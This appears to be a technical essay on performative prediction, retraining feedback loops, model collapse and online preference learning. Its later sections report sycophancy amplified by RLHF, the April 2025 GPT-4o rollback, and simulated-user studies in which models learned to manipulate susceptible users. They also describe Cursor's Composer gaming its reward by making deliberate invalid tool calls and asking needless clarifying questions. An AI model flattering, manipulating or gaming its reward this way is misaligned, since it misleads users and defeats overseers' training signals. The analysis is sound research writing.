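Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that the company sees after deploying $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on an example $z$, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

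A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model fits its data better:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is optimal if no other model does better when each is tested on the data that results from its own deployment. A model is stable if no other model does better when both are tested on the data that results from deploying the first. Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so the company has no reason to keep changing it.

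An example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted to tickets, shows the difference. Without the model, staff resolve 70% of easy tickets and 30% of hard ones. The model predicts 50% plus $\theta$ for easy tickets and 50% minus $\theta$ for hard ones, and each point of $\theta$ moves both true rates 0.2 points further from 50%. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% for easy tickets, but once staff use it, they resolve 74% of those tickets. Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 74%, the next round gives 74.8%, and the predictions approach 75%. When the model predicts 75%, staff resolve exactly 75%, so the model is stable.

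The optimal model predicts that 83% of easy tickets will be resolved, but staff then resolve only 77%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The model is optimal only for the loss that the company chose to measure, and it leaves customers with hard tickets worse off, since their resolution rate falls to 23%.

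The two models are close together here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In one version of its example, $\theta$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, deploying it makes every data point equal to $0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z+\theta^2/2$. The performative risk is therefore $-0.25\,\theta^2$, and each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75. Starting from $\theta=1$, the loss is $-0.25$. Moving to 0.75 would lower it to $-0.28$ on the data collected so far, but deployment changes the data and the loss rises to $-0.14$. Each round lowers the loss on the existing data but raises it after deployment, and $\theta$ converges to 0, which has the highest risk of all.

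The company could not detect this from its own data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether a model is stable requires data from only that model, while checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on the latest data converges to a unique stable model if

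$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves when the model changes by one unit. This distance is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ is the minimum rate at which that slope rises as the model moves away from its best fit.

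To see why the ratio matters, take two models a distance $\Delta$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta\Delta$ at any point. At the best fit to the first model's data, the first slope is zero, so the second is at most $\varepsilon\beta\Delta$. Because slopes rise by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the best fit to the second model's data can be at most $\varepsilon\beta\Delta/\gamma$ away. If $G(\theta)$ is the model that results from retraining on the data of $\theta$, then

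$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\rho\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Each round of retraining therefore changes the model by at most $\rho$ times as much as the round before. The changes shrink geometrically, so the models converge, and the distance to the stable model shrinks at the same rate. With $\rho=0.5$, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold. With $\rho=0.95$, the same reduction takes about 135 rounds.

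A low $\rho$ doesn't guarantee a good model, since Miller and colleagues' example has $\rho=0.75$. The condition can also easily fail. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a certain kind of ticket will reopen, and staff review those tickets only if the prediction is above 1/2. Assume for simplicity that reviewed tickets never reopen and the others always do.

If the first model predicts 0, nobody reviews the tickets and they all reopen. The retrained model predicts 1, so staff review every ticket and none reopen. The next model predicts 0 again, and the predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1. This is Perdomo and colleagues' threshold example in a customer-service setting. It has no stable model, because any prediction up to 1/2 leads to an outcome of 1 and any higher prediction leads to 0. A tiny change in the model can reverse every outcome, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the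 change in outcomes relative to the change in the model.

Decisions of this kind are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Earlier research found a jump in actual graduation rates at the cutoff.

Stable models exist when feedback is strong but smooth. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding one becomes PPAD-hard once retraining stops bringing models closer together. No one knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems.

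### Mixing models instead of choosing one

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the company draw a model at random for each request. A mixture $\mu$ of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Write $L(\theta',\theta)$ for the average loss of model $\theta'$ on the data that $\theta$ produces. The mixture's gap is then

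$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta,\theta)\big]-\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta',\theta)\big],$$

and a small gap makes the mixture approximately stable. The table shows the gap in the ticket example for equal mixtures of two predictions, with squared error as the loss.

| Predictions in the mixture | Loss of the mixture | Loss of always predicting 1/2 on the same data | Gap |
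|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.2601 | 0.25 | 0.0101 |

Alternating between predictions of 0 and 1 is far from stable, because every prediction is wrong. Mixing a model that predicts just below 1/2 with one that predicts just above it is almost stable, because about half the tickets then reopen and no fixed prediction does much better on them than these two models do.

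Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, leads to a stable mixture whatever the distribution map. Suppose the learner deploys $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ and observes one example $z_t$ from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ each time. Low regret means that no fixed model would have had a much lower total loss on $z_1,\dots,z_T$. Now let the company draw one of those $T$ models at random for each new request. Each $z_t$ was a fresh draw from the data that $\theta_t$ produces, so the luck in these draws averages out to zero. In expectation, the mixture's gap is at most

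$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The proof needs no assumption about how people react, because its regret bounds hold even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the model. But stability, like ordinary regret, compares the system with an alternative without accounting for how people would react to that alternative. Low regret therefore guarantees stability but not optimality, although in the ticket example the mixture also approaches the lowest possible loss.

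Ordinary retraining can be a no-regret learner, depending on which data it uses. Retraining on only the latest data predicts 0, 1, 0, 1, and its loss per round is 0.75 higher than that of a constant prediction of 1/2. Retraining on all data so far predicts the average of past outcomes. Its predictions begin 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach 1/2. For squared error on predictions between 0 and 1, the standard regret bound for this method implies that the mixture's gap is at most $(\ln T+1)/T$, or about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

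Old data can help even when a company wants a single model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on earlier snapshots of the data as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest alone.

Keeping old data conflicts with the earlier advice to make a router forget old results. Old data damp the swings that the model itself causes, but they also slow its response to external shifts. A company that faces both has to decide which is the greater danger, and the theorem doesn't determine which. If customers' reactions change after the company has built its mixture, the guarantee no longer covers data collected after the change.

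The mixture also includes the early, bad models, and producing it can take many deployments. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of examples a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore developed a method that needs fewer deployments. The company deploys a model and measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data. It uses this slope to rule out roughly half of the remaining range of models, then deploys a model from the middle of the rest. At the end, it calculates how much weight to give each deployed model, which requires no further deployments.

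For a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerated gap $g$, this takes about

$$d\,\log(1/g)$$

deployments, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better in the worst case when $g$ is small. Cutting the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many deployments under the general bound for gradient descent, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. With the new method, a model with 26 parameters needs about 60 more, before constants. For a language model with billions of weights, the number is hopelessly large.

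Both results also need a convex loss, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl, to guarantee a stable mixture. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorems apply more directly to a small router or ticket model than to the language model. When $\rho\le1$, the company can also average the parameters of the models in the faster method's mixture and use the resulting single model instead. This would fail in the threshold example, because averaging 0.49 and 0.51 gives 0.5, and a constant prediction of 0.5 makes every ticket reopen.

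### What retraining converges to under strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, approaches strong feedback differently. He assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. If the company deploys predictions $f$, the average outcome for an item $x$ is

$$a f^*(x)+b f(x),$$

where $f^*$ is the stable signal, $a$ is its strength and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. In his main example, $f$ predicts how long people will watch a video. The signal is the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

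Hardt adds a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ to the squared error, which pulls predictions towards zero. Minimising the sum for each item gives the recursion

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a f^*+b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Take an item with $f^*=1$, signal strength 0.5 and feedback 1.5, and start with a prediction of 0.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.375 | 4.06 | Grows without limit |
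| Penalty $\delta=1$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1 |

Without the penalty, each round multiplies the previous change by 1.5. With it, the factor is $1.5/2=0.75$, and the predictions converge to

$$\frac{a}{1+\delta-b}\,f^*.$$

Any penalty above $b-1$ makes positive feedback converge. Such penalties are called regularisation, and their usual purpose is to keep a model from fitting noise.

The limit is not a stable model in the earlier sense, because at a prediction of 1 the average outcome is $0.5+1.5=2$, twice the prediction. Without the penalty, the loss has a stable point at $-1$, where the average outcome is $0.5-1.5=-1$, matching the prediction. But all the signs there are reversed, so the best videos get the lowest predictions, and the platform's treatment of them makes those predictions come true. Stability would therefore be the wrong aim for a company that mainly needs a ranking,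 since the penalised model ranks the videos correctly even though its predictions are inaccurate.

Such a company can also rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the direction of the signal, however strong the positive feedback is, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence can be slow. If an outcome is 10% quality and 90% the model's own influence, plain retraining converges but takes 22 rounds to remove nine-tenths of the initial error.

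The result of retraining depends on the signal, which is the part of the outcome that is independent of the model. Such a signal is plausible when something outside the loop helps determine the outcome, such as whether a refund reached a bank account or whether a program passes its tests. It is less plausible when an automated judge favors the same answers as the model, or when customers have formed their idea of a good answer by using the assistant.

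A stable signal may also be the wrong one to train on. If customers have always enjoyed flattery, the part of their ratings that doesn't depend on the model reflects that taste, and retraining will teach the model to flatter. The next section covers training on such ratings.

Feedback that differs between items can also make the ranking wrong. With a penalty of 1, an answer with a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2 gets a prediction of 0.28. An answer with a weaker signal of 0.4 but feedback of 1.2 gets 0.5 and so ranks higher. Hardt's formulas cover this case and show that retraining still converges, but possibly to the wrong order. The analysis also requires every kind of item to keep appearing in the data. A system that stops showing an answer gets no signal about it, just as a router gets none about a model it never tries.

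### Training on generated text

Language models can shape their own training data more directly, because the text they generate enters the training sets of later models. As *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts, researchers reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the real data, an effect called model collapse.

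Sampling explains much of why rare expressions disappear when models are retrained on generated text. If an expression makes up one in 1,000 entries in the real data, and a model that reproduces this frequency generates 1,000 entries, there is a 37% chance that the expression never appears. If it is missing, a successor that copies the frequencies in this sample will never use it, and neither will any later model trained only on generated text.

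*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same process for a normal distribution. When each generation fits its distribution to data drawn from the previous one, the mean drifts arbitrarily far and the variance shrinks to zero. With 100 values per generation and the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to less than 1% of its original value after 500 generations.

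Those experiments replaced the old data in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with adding generated data to the original real data. Replacing the data led towards collapse, while adding to it avoided collapse. This held for language models of various sizes and designs, and for models that generate molecules and images.

Simple arithmetic shows why keeping data helps. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of fixed size, and one batch contributes a sampling variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after $t$ generations the variance is $t$. If the batches accumulate, the $t$-th makes up only $1/t$ of the data and contributes $1/t^2$. The total variance then never exceeds

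$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64.$$

That is still 64% more than with only the first batch, which was real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* also notes that accumulating too much generated data gives a worse final model than training only on real data.

Some theoretical results sound much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises one in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Some researchers mean that a model gets worse until it is useless, while others also include a model that stops improving as its training set grows. A small share of flawed data can stop a model from improving without making it useless, much as an error shared across a judge's grades limits how much additional grades can help.

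Hardt analyzes how real data correct a language model's errors. If each new training set contains a share $1-\lambda$ of real text and a share $\lambda$ of text from the latest model, each retraining multiplies the difference between the model's word probabilities and the real ones by $\lambda$. Even a small share of real text therefore eventually removes the difference. If the company instead keeps all the text in one growing pool and retrains on it, the difference shrinks only like $t^{-s}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $s$ is the share of real text in each addition.

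| Real share of new data | Rounds to cut the error tenfold, latest mix only | Rounds to cut the error tenfold, keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | About 100 |
| 10% | 22 | About 10 billion |

The last column leaves out constants, but it still shows that a large pool of old text takes very long to correct. This is consistent with the experiments on accumulation, where the original pool was real and needed no correction, and keeping it limited the sampling errors. Hardt excludes sampling errors by assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so a model trained purely on its own text would stay exactly as it was. His results therefore show how real data pull a model back, but they can't show that a model trained without real data is safe.

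Nobody knows precisely what share of the training data is real. Generated text on the web is often hard to tell apart from human text, and people who use chatbots may start to write like them, so even human text is no longer fully independent of the models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that training stays stable when the proportion of real data is high enough. A company can best maintain that proportion by keeping an archive of text whose origin it knows and adding verified new text to it.

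A check from outside the loop can also provide a stable signal. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a router that learns from answers it helped to generate. The router chose between the fast and slow modes of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and frozen weights. It made this choice separately for each of five attempts at a question. A fixed score that rewarded correctness and slightly penalized length determined the best attempt, and the router then trained to predict the mode used in that attempt.

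The loop stabilised and modestly raised the average score, from 0.483 when choosing between the modes at random to 0.500. But the stable router was far from the best one. On maths problems, the slow mode scored 0.713 and the fast mode 0.113, yet the router chose the slow mode only 56% of the time and scored 0.452. Choosing it 90% of the time, the maximum the router's design allowed, would have scored about 0.65. The penalty in the router's training loss probably kept it close to an even split. The router was also stable with respect to that loss, which measures how well it predicts the winning mode rather than how well it answers questions.

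### How certain a retrained model is

Gao and colleagues mainly asked how precisely a company can know the parameters of a model retrained in such a loop. An ordinary confidence interval treats the latest data as a sample from a fixed distribution. In a feedback loop, the previous model determined that distribution and had sampling errors of its own. If the last round's estimate was too high, this round's data come from the wrong distribution, and part of the error carries over.

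For a model with one parameter, let $g$ be the change in the retrained model per unit change in the deployed one, and let $\sigma^2$ be the sampling variance that each round adds. The variance $V_t$ then follows

$$V_{t+1}=g^2V_t+\sigma^2,$$

and levels off at $\sigma^2/(1-g^2)$. Ignoring the first term makes the interval too narrow.

Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market in which the model's predictions changed who applied for loans. They ran the strong-feedback version 10,000 times with 95% intervals. The "current target" is the result the procedure would give in a given round with unlimited data.

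| Method | Intervals containing the current target | Intervals containing the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| One round of training | 95.0% | 4.4% |
| Retraining, ignoring inherited error | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| Retraining, including inherited error | 94.7% | 96.6% |

The first row shows the largest failure, where one round of training gives a valid interval for the wrong quantity because the model has not yet been trained on the data that its deployment produces. The second row fits the formula well. The measured feedback was about 0.57, so the true standard error should be about 1.22 times the naive one, and nominal 95% intervals should contain their target about 89% of the time. The stable-model intervals do slightly better than the current-target ones because Gao and colleagues widen them to allow for the remaining distance between the current model and the stable one.

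In the language-model routing test, including inherited error made almost no difference. The intervals contained the stable router 98.61% of the time with it and 98.60% without it. Feedback in this test was only about 0.07, which raises the variance by less than half a percent. Repeated retraining still mattered, since the interval from a single round contained the stable router only 85% of the time.

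A company can't know in advance which case it is in, so it has to estimate the feedback. This was fairly easy in the routing test because the router's choice probabilities were known exactly. When a company doesn't know how people will respond, Gao and colleagues' method requires deploying a slightly altered version of the model for each parameter and comparing the resulting data. That is feasible for a router with five parameters, but not for a language model.

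The intervals also assume that reactions change smoothly with the model, so they don't cover staff who start reviewing tickets at a fixed cutoff. The intervals for the stable model require $\rho<1$ as well, so they don't cover feedback as strong as in Hardt's example.

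## Updating a model from its users' reactions

Companies also train language models on users' reactions to the models' answers. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer, but not what a better answer would have been. Developers therefore usually train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can use a fixed set of preferences. In the online version, the company keeps collecting preferences as the model changes, so the model's answers determine what it learns from next.

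### One round of preference learning

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the online procedure, which repeats four steps:

1. Take a prompt $x$ and draw two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current model.
2. Ask a person or an automated judge which answer is better.
3. Fit a reward model $r$ to all the comparisons so far.
4. Update the language model to give answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

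Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people's choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$\mathbb{P}(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%.

Step 4 looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

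where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and KL measures how far the two models' answer probabilities differ. The solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives short and detailed answers equally often, and detailed answers get a reward that is higher by 1. The updated model then gives detailed answers 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta=0.2$. A weaker penalty lets the model follow the reward model more closely, including where the reward model is wrong.

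The updated model generates the two answers that are compared in the next round, so its answers need to keep some variety. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* that a model that gave only one answer per prompt would add nothing to the coverage of the data and would stop improving. Their method adds a bonus for answers unlike those people have already compared, on the same principle as the upper confidence bound rule for routers.

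### What the regret bounds assume

For methods of this kind, theorists have proved bounds of the form

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big]\le C\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\pi_t$ is the model in round $t$, $J$ is a model's average true reward minus the penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the model with the highest $J$. The average loss per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, as it does for a router with fixed rewards.

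The constant $C$ can be very large. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, it contains the factor $e^{2R+R/\beta}$, where $R$ limits the size of the rewards. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 163,000, and the bound on the average loss falls below 1 only after about 26 billion comparisons. Bai and colleagues' bound does not depend on $\beta$, and its corresponding factor is about 5.

Both theorems assume that prompts come from one fixed distribution and that every comparison follows the Bradley–Terry formula with one fixed reward function, a weighted sum of known features. Customer service can violate both conditions, because the mix of questions changes and customers tire of a style they used to like. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every answer has a single reward. Its theory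 covers people who prefer short answers to detailed ones, detailed ones to friendly ones, and friendly ones to short ones. With a suitable penalty and enough variety in the data, regret can grow as slowly as a power of $\log T$. The theory still requires the preferences and the distribution of prompts to stay fixed.

The definition of $J$ in these theorems also assumes that the true reward is whatever explains people's choices. If people choose flattering answers, the best model by this standard is one that flatters.

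### Low regret on the wrong reward

A learner with lower regret on a proxy reward, such as thumbs-up, can solve fewer of its users' problems. Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles. Candid answers solve 80% of problems and get a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while flattering answers solve 70% of problems and get a thumbs-up 70% of the time. A learner with a regret of 1,000 thumbs-up over 100,000 requests has used the candid style 10,000 times and the flattering style 90,000 times, so it has solved 9,000 fewer problems than if it had always been candid. A learner with a regret of 300 has used the flattering style 97,000 times and solved 9,700 fewer.

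Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens to a language model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They use the exponential formula above to show that training increases sycophancy exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the original model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones.

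Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn a reward 1 higher than correcting answers. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time with $\beta=1$, 65% with $\beta=0.5$, and 93% with $\beta=0.25$. Even if correcting answers score higher on average, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate the trained model's answers when the penalty is weak. But if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little agreement to amplify.

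Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to raters who favour agreement. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose reducing the reward for agreeing answers, and derive the smallest deduction that stops sycophancy from rising, which is 1 in the example. Applying the deduction requires reliably recognising agreement with a false belief, which is harder in a conversation about a family quarrel than in one about arithmetic.

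A proxy can also look reliable until a company trains a model on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart from the user. About 0.1% of messages did. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. They then added the prediction to the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the larger weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its tone became more bubbly and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When training favored hearts too strongly, the model could end messages with repeated phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The earlier correlation came from versions whose heart rates differed for other reasons,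 and few of their messages were aimed only at getting hearts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure of this kind in a deployed product, an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

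The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in small A/B tests users seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

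The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, including the new signal, better memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. The company believed that these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. As a hypothetical example, if the primary reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.25 and each of three changes raises it by 0.1, any one change leaves a net penalty of 0.15, but all three together produce a net bonus of 0.05.

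This explanation is plausible and fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. But OpenAI reported no results from retraining the model without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the ratings caused. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had been more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

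In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly, which makes the harm hard to detect.

Later evidence from real conversations supports part of this concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for interactions in which an assistant might undermine users' own beliefs, values or decisions. Those with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore reinforce the behaviour, though the finding doesn't show that such training had caused it.

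### Cursor's training in real time

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models from users' reactions far more often. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

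$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The main benefit was fewer interruptions.

Tab's training uses the policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights to increase the average reward:

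$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big].$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, and the average is over the actions of the current model $\pi$. After an update changes the model, the logged actions no longer match its distribution. If the model used to make a certain edit 10% of the time and now makes it 30% of the time, the old logs contain a third as many examples of that edit as new logs would. Inverse-propensity weights can correct this in principle, but they become unstable for long outputs. Cursor therefore releases the new model quickly and collects fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round for Tab.

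By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands, in the same way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the result on its evaluation suites. If the scores don't drop significantly, it releases the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that the model being trained is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

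In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Waiting times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the greater satisfaction. The improvements are small, and Cursor's post gives no margins of error. These would be especially important if Cursor checked the results repeatedly before stopping the tests.

Training also exposed two flaws in the reward. One arose because Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose it would succeed at 30% of such tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Trying then gives an average reward of −0.4, while an invalid call removes the example from training and avoids the penalty. Cursor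 fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

The other flaw was that Composer could avoid a bad score on a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward came from the edits it made. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but did not publish the new formula. A zero reward for doing nothing had worked well for Tab, where the user loses almost nothing if no suggestion appears, but an unnecessary question from Composer wastes the time of a programmer who asked for an edit.

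Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in training on users' reactions than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object, so each attempt becomes a bug report. They say this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. In both of their examples it did not, and the bad behaviour scored higher until engineers changed the reward.

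The GPT-4o case is harder to reconcile with the argument that real users expose a model's cheats, because users in the A/B tests liked the model that OpenAI later withdrew. Real use exposed the problem within days of the full release, but only after the ratings had helped get the update approved. Users are likely to expose a cheat that causes them immediate trouble, such as code that doesn't run, and much less likely to expose one they enjoy. Coding is therefore a favourable case for Cursor's method. Even there, whether an edit stays in the code is only a proxy for whether it is good, since programmers also keep code with bugs they haven't found.

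### Old preferences and new prompts

Several methods address preferences that change over time. Suppose that in last year's 1,000 comparisons people preferred detailed answers 70% of the time, and in this year's 1,000 they preferred short ones 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to all 2,000 shows no preference either way, as if people had chosen at random. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that standard preference training treats such a change as noise in the labels, and proposes discounting older comparisons. If last year's comparisons count a tenth as much as this year's, the estimated preference for short answers is 66%. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) studies discounting theoretically for a family of reward models that includes the Bradley–Terry curve.

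Discounting helps only if people's preferences have changed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of this. It describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The table shows how often reward models agreed with trained annotators on four batches of comparisons from 2024. Random guessing would agree with them 50% of the time.

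| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on batches collected after its training data ended, so a company that stops collecting comparisons soon has an unreliable reward model. But the December model, trained on all the data without discounting older comparisons, did as well on the September batch as the September model had. One model could not easily have fit both months if annotators had reversed their preferences, so the new batches probably contained new kinds of conversations and answers. In that case, discounting would have thrown away good data. Nie and colleagues attribute the stable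 preferences to their consistent instructions to annotators. Ordinary users have no such instructions, so their preferences may drift more.

Training on old prompts did more harm than training on old comparisons. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on a measure of how much active users engaged and 1.6% better on a measure of how many users engaged at all.

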